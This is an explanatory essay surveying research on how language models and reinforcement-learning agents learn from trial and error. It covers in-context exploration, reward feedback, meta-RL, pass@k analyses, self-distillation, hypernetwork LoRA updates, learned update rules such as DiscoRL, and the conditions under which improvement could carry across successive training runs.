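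When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, showing that it could use the evidence once it had it. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports that models choose well from a record of results on small tasks but less well on larger ones. Their background knowledge also helps by suggesting a few sensible options when there are too many to try. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often commit early to a poor option if the prompt does not tell them to explore.

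Training reduces the problem. Fine-tuning the smallest Gemma model with reinforcement learning increased the share of buttons it tried by 12%, and an extra reward for untried buttons increased it further. But training the model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB worked better, and the model then matched UCB. *EVOLvE* (2024) similarly found that small models trained on recordings of optimal exploration explored better than larger models. Duan and colleagues' experiment with the Gittins index had the same result.

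### Do rewards in the prompt make a difference?

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that a language model that improves over several attempts is learning from the rewards, though the improvement could have other causes. They put the model's earlier answers into its prompt, each with a numerical reward, and alternated between telling it to try something different and telling it to build on its best answers. In Game of 24, one of the tasks, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the 50 attempts were independent. The rewards were GPT-4.1's own ratings of whether the remaining numbers could still make 24.

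Seeing earlier answers could help just by stopping the model from repeating them. Song and colleagues tested this by removing the rewards and asking only for a different answer each time, and the model did clearly worse. They also asked a model to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, which it couldn't have remembered. With only a numerical score as feedback, its answers contained more and more of the real wording over 200 attempts, while independent attempts soon stopped improving. But the model may have raised its score partly by writing longer answers, since the measure does not penalise extra words.

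Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (also titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*). They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts at two sets of programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The attempts came with true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or no rewards. In all four cases, the model did better than it did without earlier attempts. It did only slightly worse with reversed rewards, which made the worst attempt appear to be the best, than with true rewards.

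Kwon and colleagues then tested six models on 60 programming problems each, using the same five earlier attempts with different rewards. In 213 of the 360 model-problem pairs, the earlier attempts didn't help. In 133, they helped, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well as true ones. True rewards did best in the remaining 14.

That last figure probably understates how useful the rewards were. Kwon and colleagues count a tie as evidence that the rewards made no difference, and ties are presumably common because many programs pass all their tests or none. Without ties, true rewards would come first by chance in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or about 49, even if the rewards had no effect.

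The measurements of copying are more convincing. When Qwen-3.5-9B saw ten earlier programs without rewards, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16% to 34%. With true rewards, it copied the best program 3.0% of the time instead of 1.8%, but moving that program to the end of the list raised the figure to 13.2%. Labelling every attempt a failure or telling the model to try something different hardly reduced the copying. Replacing the attempts with written reflections on them lowered the share of copies to about 12%.

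Differences in the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for Game of 24, kept as many earlier attempts as would fit, and attached rewards to single steps. Kwon and colleagues used smaller models, none with more than 100 billion parameters, showed at most ten attempts, and gave one total reward for each. Their results show that a rising learning curve is poor evidence of reinforcement learning unless researchers also test the model with false rewards, but not that every language model ignores rewards.

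### Training language models to use several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-4B with the meta-reinforcement-learning objective, which adds up reward over a whole trial (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*). In each trial, the model makes up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. Success on a later attempt counts towards the reward for earlier actions and for the reflection that preceded it.

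A discount factor between attempts determines how much exploration is worth. Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds 40% of the time, while an exploratory one always fails but guarantees success on the next. The trial ends with the first success. With a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt, exploring first is worth 0.60. Three ordinary attempts are worth

0.4 + 0.6 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.6² × (0.6² × 0.4) ≈ 0.60,

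so the model has no reason to prefer either. With a factor of 0.9, exploring is worth 0.90 and ordinary attempts only 0.73. Jiang and colleagues usually used 0.6, but the puzzle game MineSweeper, where early clicks reveal where the mines are, benefited from 0.9.

The table compares their method with the best ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm they tried. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

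| Task | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | Meta-training, 1 attempt | Meta-training, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model did worse than the ordinarily trained one on its first attempt but much better by its third, as one would expect if it had learned to explore. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but meta-training took about twice as long because its attempts had to run one after another. The benefit extended to unfamiliar household tasks in a text game. After training on four other kinds of task, the meta-trained model succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for the ordinarily trained model.

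Reflections were more useful than a raw record here too. The model solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles with only its reflections in context, compared with 34.8% with only its earlier moves. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models tend to copy raw attempts.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, researchers trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and blackjack, with three episodes per trial and a reward for each success. They then tested the models on Maze and Mastermind, which were not in the training set. They report that the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2 and did much better than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

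These are new families on the scale used earlier for unfamiliar tasks. But Mastermind is close to Wordle, because in both the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, so Maze is the harder test of transfer. In both Mastermind and Maze, most of the useful information comes from observations, such as the position of a wall, rather than from the reward at the end. The models have clearly become better at learning from experience, but a test with false rewards could easily show that they hardly use the rewards.

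Other researchers use training to improve how a model keeps its experience. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), a rule determines how the agent's instructions change between episodes, and an outer loop improves that rule. *MetaExp* (2026) trains a model once to write, revise and reuse a store of experience, then freezes its weights and starts it on new kinds of task with an empty store.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of memory

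ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.50% among the leading AI models at the benchmark's release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

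The set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what stays in its context. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. The other harness let Astra use context-management features that OpenAI designed.

The foundation published both scores on the same day and for the same model, so further training can't explain the gap of 37 points. The gap probably comes from memory, because a model can't use what it discovered about the rules if the discovery has dropped out of the context or is buried among hundreds of moves. If so, Astra could already work out most of the rules with the standard harness, and mainly lacked a good way to keep what it had found. GPT-4's summaries of its button presses and the reflections on Sokoban support the same conclusion. But context management can include several techniques, such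 as summarising old moves and preserving earlier reasoning, and two scores aren't enough to tell which of them mattered.

The results show that language models can explore unfamiliar environments, which was reasonable to doubt when GPT-4 was getting stuck on a task with five buttons. It is much less clear how Astra learns. It might form hypotheses about the rules and test them, or it might recognise combinations of rules it knows from other games. We also can't tell from the scores how much it practised similar games during training. Researchers could learn more by plotting Astra's progress from attempt to attempt and by giving it false information about which attempts had succeeded. Even a perfect score would do little to answer Byrnes's doubts about fixed weights, because they concern much longer series of discoveries than one game requires.

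### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

On the slower timescale, trial and error changes a model's weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. The learning algorithm then makes the successful solutions more likely.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares solutions to the same problem. In its simplest form, each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

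The chance of finding a right solution therefore matters a great deal. If a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts (p = 2%), its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. A group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, which is enough for training to make progress. If p = 0, pass@k is 0 for every k, so attempts at that problem never produce a reward to learn from.

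Pass@k can thus help to distinguish two effects of training. Raising p from 2% to 50% makes the model far more useful but hardly changes pass@256, because at 2%, 256 attempts already almost always include a correct solution. If p rose from zero, the model would have gained a new ability.

Researchers usually report the average success rate over many problems, which can hide large differences between problems. If every Sokoban puzzle had a success probability of 41.6%, three independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.584³, or about 80%, of the puzzles. The model with ordinary training solved only 44.1% in three attempts, so it must have solved nearly the same puzzles each time.

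### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and tasks with images. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23.

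An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise one measure and lower the other.

| | p before training | p after training | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 5.5% | 30% | 96% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning concentrates on solutions that already succeed fairly often, and it can lose rare ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They also find that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger model.

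One weakness of the AIME figures is that a model can guess the answer, which is always a whole number from 0 to 999. The chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 random guesses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and the trained model then kept its lead on AIME even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning.

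Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks the original model did poorly on, and on some mathematics tests pass@k still fell for large k. The original model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which may be the source of some of the trained model's strategies.

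Rewards may also matter less than expected when training changes a model's weights. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain they produced must have come from abilities the model already had. The effect was largely absent in other model families.

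These findings are compatible if the result depends on the problems used in training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what pre-training had covered. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the training problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when the model had already mastered them or when they were far beyond its ability.

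### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

By 2026, systems were solving problems that few people can solve. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026).

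Many of these manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People still have to check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Mathematicians need to check the other manuscripts, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

A correct proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data, so the verified results show that such systems can do more than reproduce solutions from it. But a new proof may combine known strategies. OpenAI has published little about the method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success comes from reinforcement learning and how much from better pre-training, a search through many attempts, or human choices about which problems to try.

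The results also make it harder to distinguish new abilities from more reliable ones. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. The model could already do each step, but it can now complete a proof that it would almost never have completed before.

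With groups of eight attempts, the original model would complete such a proof in only about one of every 131,000 groups, so practicing on it directly would be nearly useless. It would complete a five-step proof in 3% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Training on short proofs could make the model reliable at each step, and it could then complete longer proofs. A model may therefore eventually learn to solve a problem that earns it no reward at the start, provided that easier problems lead up to it.

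### Looking for a strategy that pre-training did not supply

A smaller model would be better for settling the dispute than the large companies' models, because nobody can search those models' training data for every form of a strategy. Researchers could write the smaller model's pre-training text themselves and leave out one strategy, much as Byrnes proposes to leave out linear algebra. They would then need problems that are practically impossible without that strategy and whose answers are too long to guess.

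Before any reinforcement learning, researchers should let the model attempt each problem far more often than it will during training. If it fails all of 1,024 attempts, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. With 10,000 attempts during training, the model could still succeed up to 30 times and build on those successes. The researchers should also search the failed attempts for the strategy, since the model might use it correctly and then make a mistake elsewhere.

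They could then train two copies on the same problems, ordered from easy to hard, with true rewards for one and random rewards for the other. A third copy would attempt the same problems with its weights fixed, keeping notes and rewards in its context. If only the copy with true rewards began to use the missing strategy, it would have learned the strategy through weight updates based on its own trial and error. If the third copy also found the strategy, changing the weights would have been unnecessary.

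The series of easier problems should be tested separately, because a well-chosen series can reveal much of the solution. Researchers could repeat the training with the same problems in random order, and with some of the intermediate ones removed. The fewer intermediate problems the model needs, the more of the strategy it has found on its own.

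## What it takes to carry improvement from one training run to the next

Suppose a transformer learns new Dark Room tasks much faster than A3C. Its weights store its search method, but it loses what it learned about each task when the context is gone, so it will learn the next task just as fast, but no faster. If researchers then train a larger transformer, they run the same training program, with the same update rule and the same need for data. The faster procedure exists only inside the first network, so it does not by itself improve the algorithm that trains the second.

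Researchers are trying to close this gap by moving what a model has learned in context into its weights, training a network to serve as the update rule, or having language models write new training algorithms.

### Moving a lesson from the context into the weights

The obvious way to make a lesson permanent is to train the model on examples of it. This often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages older abilities. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which one model acts as both teacher and student:

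1. The student sees only a question. The teacher sees the same question and an expert's answer, with an instruction to respond in its own words.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. At each token of that answer, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
4. The program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
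5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a running average.

In symbols, the loss is

L(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ} [ log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c) ],

where x is the question, c is the expert's answer and y is the student's own answer. The loss is zero when the student answers without help as the teacher answers with help.

Suppose the next token is the name of a tool. The student assigns a probability of 60% to "search" and 40% to "lookup", while the teacher, which has been given the expert's answer, assigns 20% and 80%. The loss for this token is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. If an update changes the student's probabilities to 40% and 60%, the loss falls to about 0.10.

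Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the expert's text, which may be very unlike what it would write itself. In a test of choosing the right software tool, fine-tuning moved the model 1.26 units from its original behaviour, on the same scale as the loss above. The teacher was only 0.68 units away, although all its answers were correct, compared with 42% for the model without demonstrations. According to earlier work that Shenfeld and colleagues cite, smaller shifts cause less forgetting.

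In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on tool use, then chemistry, then medicine. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made each skill decline once training moved on to the next. The model was also taught about natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended. Some of the test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

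| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The weights therefore held nearly everything the context could have supplied. In the skill tests, the trained model also kept its lead with up to 128 attempts per question, so training had done more than make it more reliable at answers it could already find.

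Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns in context. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.3 points lower on the science questions than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored 6.9 points higher. Self-distillation also takes about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long, and it doesn't eliminate forgetting.

These experiments used expert demonstrations, not trial and error. One could replace the expert's answer with a log of the model's own attempts and rewards. The student would then learn to act on its first attempt as the teacher does after several, and its next attempts would build on that. But Kwon and colleagues found that smaller models mostly copy earlier attempts regardless of reward, and self-distillation would train that copying into the student.

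### Weight updates in under a second

Self-distillation needs a training run for every new lesson. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight changes directly. The language model reads a document once, and the hypernetwork turns its activations at each layer into two narrow matrices, A and B. The program then adjusts some of that layer's weights W:

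W′ = W + αBA,

where α is a learned scale. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights. If A and B are eight numbers wide, they contain only 64,000 numbers between them. Such a compact change is called a LoRA adapter.

The hypernetwork trains on many documents, with questions about each. Its loss compares the adapted model's answers, given without access to the document, with the original model's answers, given with the document. The hypernetwork therefore learns to predict the result of distilling a document into the weights.

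Charakorn and colleagues compared it with actual distillation on 100 reading-comprehension examples. A score of 100% means the model answers as well as it does with the document in its context.

| Method | Score | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |
| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
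| Distillation with the test question itself | 98.8% | 8.8 seconds |

As with Algorithm Distillation, a network learned to imitate a slow procedure and became much faster than the original. The speed again comes from extensive training beforehand, on millions of examples. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would overtake the hypernetwork if distillation used hundreds or thousands of questions per document.

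The approach also works to some extent on much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for a language model with 284 billion parameters. With the adapter and no document in its context, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 points more than without the adapter. This measures how well the model can recite a document, which is easier than using what the document says. The paper presents the system as a basis for further training.

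One of Byrnes's readers suggested Doc-to-LoRA as evidence that language models are getting better at continual learning. Byrnes liked the idea but did not think it was continual learning in his sense. The design gives his view some support, because the hypernetwork processes each section of a long document separately and then joins the adapters, so nothing it takes from chapter 1 can help it with chapter 2. In principle, a program could install the first adapter before the model reads the second chapter, and so on through the book. The model's weights would then change as it read, which is what Byrnes thinks people need when they study linear algebra.

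### When old knowledge should change

A system that trains repeatedly has to keep what is still true and replace what isn't. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods for doing this on Qwen3-8B over a series of training stages, and finds that none did best everywhere. Some of the methods change the model's weights, others rewrite its instructions, and others compress its context.

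| What changes between stages | A method that did well | A method that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from tool use to finance to biology | Self-distillation ended at or above the original model in all three | GEPA, which rewrites the instructions, gained almost 40% in finance and then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts in Wikipedia, from month to month | GRPO learned changed facts and kept the unchanged ones | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
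| Company reports from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, from roughly 50% | GRPO got worse on both earlier and later years |

Self-distillation's poor result with changed facts is weak evidence about Shenfeld and colleagues' method, because the benchmark used a different version. Their teacher sees the new information, but the benchmark's teacher is the model from the previous stage, so it pulls the student back towards the old facts. Shenfeld and colleagues' test with natural disasters doesn't show whether their method can replace old facts either, since the model had no earlier answers about them.

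GRPO's two results show how much depends on the reward. A program can check whether an answer contains the current fact. But a company's share price moves for many reasons that its report doesn't mention, so a bad analysis often earns a reward.

In another test, an agent had to complete chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step chains with written advice from earlier attempts, compared with 32.4% without it. An 8-billion-parameter model completed none until the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successes. It then completed 40.0% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

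All these methods can help a model retain what it has learned. But in each of them, people designed the procedure for retaining it, and that procedure does not improve from one round to the next.

### A learned update rule

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces DiscoRL, a system in which a trained network serves as the update rule for other networks. People usually write the formula for what a reinforcement-learning agent should learn from each step, as in temporal-difference learning. In DiscoRL, the trained "meta-network" instead supplies targets for the agent's outputs.

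The details of the design come from a blogger's notes on the paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The agent outputs a probability for each action, together with two lists of predictions, one about the situation and one about each action. Nobody specifies what these predictions should be about. The meta-network reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings, and produces a target for each of these outputs. The agent's weights then change to bring its outputs closer to the targets:

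loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux.

Here π is the agent's policy, y and z are its predictions, and the symbols with hats are the targets. D measures the distance between a target and the agent's output. The last term trains two more outputs towards targets that people defined. One of these outputs estimates the value of each action.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. A large population of agents learns from these targets, each in its own environment, and the researchers measure how well the agents do. They then adjust the meta-network's weights η along the meta-gradient:

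∇_η J ≈ E[ (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J) ].

The first factor is how much a change in the meta-network would change the agents' weights θ after their updates. The second is how much that change in θ would affect their reward J. Suppose that increasing one of the meta-network's weights by 0.01 would increase one of an agent's weights by 0.02, and that the agent's reward rises by 3 for each unit of that weight. The reward would then rise by 0.06, so training increases the meta-network's weight.

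Researchers can then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. The improvement therefore carries over to the next training run, unlike an inner algorithm's improvement.

### The scores, the cost and an independent check

Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a larger set of environments. According to the blogger's notes, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, beating all published rules designed by people. On the scale normally used for Atari, 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's level.

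Disco57 also did better than existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had not trained on, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103 came close to the best known result on Sokoban. These results are strong evidence that a learned rule can outperform hand-designed ones, including on unfamiliar games.

The search for Disco57 used 1,024 specialised processor cores for 64 hours (about 66,000 core-hours), and the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores for 60 hours (about 123,000 core-hours). The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as much experience as three full training runs on each game.

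In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested Disco103 with small networks that received numbers describing the state of the game, whereas DeepMind's agents had received images. His agents trained for 4 million steps, rather than the 200 million in DeepMind's Atari tests. He compared Disco103 with DQN and with a rule of his own, training five agents per method on each task.

| Task | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
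|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better than Disco103 on four of the six tasks, including two Atari games, so Disco103 is not better than DQN for every purpose. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, since a rule may need larger networks or longer training to perform well.

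Gaspard trained his own rule on 16 artificial games, in which random neural networks determined what the actions did and how much reward they earned. Such games take people no effort to design, so a learned rule could be trained on new ones indefinitely. On all 26 games he tested, the trained rule did better on average than the same network before training. DQN still did better on most of the 26, and Gaspard could not tell whether more training would close the gap.

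### How much can the search discover?

Byrnes objects that searches for new learning algorithms cover very small spaces, which is a fair description of some earlier work. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) searches only among algorithms that share one template and are mathematically guaranteed to improve the policy. A neural network supplies just one part, the penalty for changing the policy too much. There are infinitely many such penalties, but the rest of the algorithm is always the same.

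An earlier DeepMind paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), searched more widely by letting training determine both what an agent predicts and how it learns from its predictions. The resulting rule had its own substitute for value estimates. It was trained only on toy problems but also worked on Atari games, though it did not match the best algorithms there.

DiscoRL's search space is large enough to include a rule that people had not found. Its agents make predictions that often rise before large rewards and contain information about how random their future actions will be. These predictions differ from ordinary value estimates, and nobody specified them in advance. So Byrnes's objection is too strong if it means that such a search can only adjust known algorithms.

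It is more convincing as a point about how much people still decide. The designers chose the agent's types of output, how its weights move towards the targets, and the length of experience that the meta-network reads. The rule can't give the agent a new kind of memory, make it plan ahead, or choose which tasks it practises. The meta-gradient also makes only small changes, each of which has to help, so it could miss a very different algorithm that works only when all its parts are in place.

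The meta-network is a recurrent network, not a transformer. It processes each stretch of experience from end to beginning, so its target for a step can depend on what happened afterwards. A transformer could probably do the same, since Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork already uses attention to produce weight updates. In either case, people would still have designed the meta-gradient that trains the rule. A better rule makes agents learn faster but doesn't improve the search for the next rule.

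### Language models as designers of algorithms

A language model that writes code can in principle search the space of all programs. It proposes a learning algorithm, a computer trains agents with it, and the model receives the scores before proposing another. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares this approach with evolving a neural network and turning a learned network into a readable formula. According to the paper, researchers usually compare discovered algorithms with hand-designed ones and seldom compare the discovery methods with each other.

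*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found new algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. AlphaEvolve combines a language model with repeated selection of the best programs. One of the new algorithms is a variant of a standard method in which players repeatedly adjust their strategies towards the actions they regret not taking. The variant changes how much weight it gives old results depending on how unstable the learning has been. According to the paper's summary, the new algorithms outperformed the best existing ones.

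*DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks that test this ability more systematically. In one task, a language model can change a PPO program and see the results on the Atari-style games Breakout and Freeway. The final score also depends on hidden games, so an algorithm that works well only on Breakout and Freeway scores badly.

The researchers also had an automated system improve the instructions they gave the model. One of the resulting prompts includes advice to start with the size of the agent's network, described as the most reliable improvement, and to tune the learning rate and avoid extreme settings. The model could still invent a new update rule, but the advice steers it towards adjustments that any experienced programmer would try. That may be sensible when attempts are limited, but it makes the space the model explores much smaller than the space of all programs.

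The same prompt lists a starting score of 70.2 on Breakout, with a standard deviation of 22.3, and a score of 82.6 for the version that did best on a hidden game. Freeway stayed at about 62. The gain on Breakout is smaller than the standard deviation of the starting score, so measuring it accurately would take many runs.

These experiments are not yet self-improvement, because the algorithms they produce, such as a better poker algorithm, don't train the language model that wrote them. Self-improvement would occur if a model improved the algorithm used for its own training, and the next model trained with that algorithm was better at finding further improvements.

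### Five conditions for lasting improvement

A loop that carries improvement from one training run to the next needs a reliable signal to tell improvements from failures, and exploration that reaches better behaviour than the current system's. The next system has to retain the gains, and those gains have to carry over to producing its successor. The gains also must not shrink from round to round.

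The effects of these conditions multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each round improves a system's ability to do research by 20%. The table shows its ability after ten rounds, relative to the start, if every condition holds and if one partly fails.

| What happens | Condition affected | Ability after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every round brings a gain of 20% | none | 6.19 |
| One change in ten looks good but lowers ability by 20% | signal | 4.13 |
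| Half the rounds find no improvement | exploration | 2.49 |
| Each round also loses 10% through forgetting | retention | 2.16 |
| Only half of each gain carries over | transfer | 2.59 |
| The gain halves each round | lasting gains | 1.46 |

A score can be correct and still be a poor signal. With Gaspard's learned rule, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284 on Space Invaders, close to DQN's average of 297, while the other two scored 19 and 34. A researcher who trained only one agent could have concluded that the rule was nearly as good as DQN or that it was almost useless. If half of all accepted changes raised ability by 20% and half lowered it by 20%, the system would get worse, because each pair of one gain and one loss would multiply its ability by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

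Meta-gradients explore in small steps, so they can reach a new algorithm only if every step along the way is an improvement. A language model can propose a very different algorithm directly, but most such proposals will probably fail, and testing each one takes a training run.

A small amount of forgetting can greatly reduce the growth rate. A 20% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves a net gain of 8%, and a loss of one-sixth would cancel the gain completely. DiscoRL's results show that a learning rule can transfer from one set of games to another, but transferring from games to language-model training would be a much larger step.

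Shrinking gains are different from the other failures in the table because they put a ceiling on the total. If the first gain is 20% and each later one is half the one before, the system's ability levels off near

1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.46.

It reaches 1.44 after five rounds, and another thousand rounds would hardly change it. If the gain stayed at 20% per round, it would reach 2.49 after five rounds and about 38 after twenty.

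Repeating Algorithm Distillation can stop producing gains after a few rounds. Suppose A3C masters a task in 1,000 episodes, and a transformer trained on every tenth episode of A3C's histories needs 100. A second transformer, trained on every tenth episode of the first one's histories, might need only 10. A third, trained the same way, would have to master the task in a single episode, which is impossible if finding the goal takes several.

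Gains can also stay constant while rounds take longer. Suppose every round still raises ability by 20% but takes twice as long as the one before. Ten rounds then take 1,023 times as long as the first, and after that, each tenfold increase in total time raises ability by only about 80%.

A more capable system might do the research faster, which could offset the rising difficulty. If its speed grew in proportion to its ability, each round would take 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67, times as long as the last, so progress would still slow down. Progress would accelerate only if the work required grew by less than 20% per round. At exactly 20%, each round would take as long as the last, and above that, the feedback would reduce the slowdown without preventing it.
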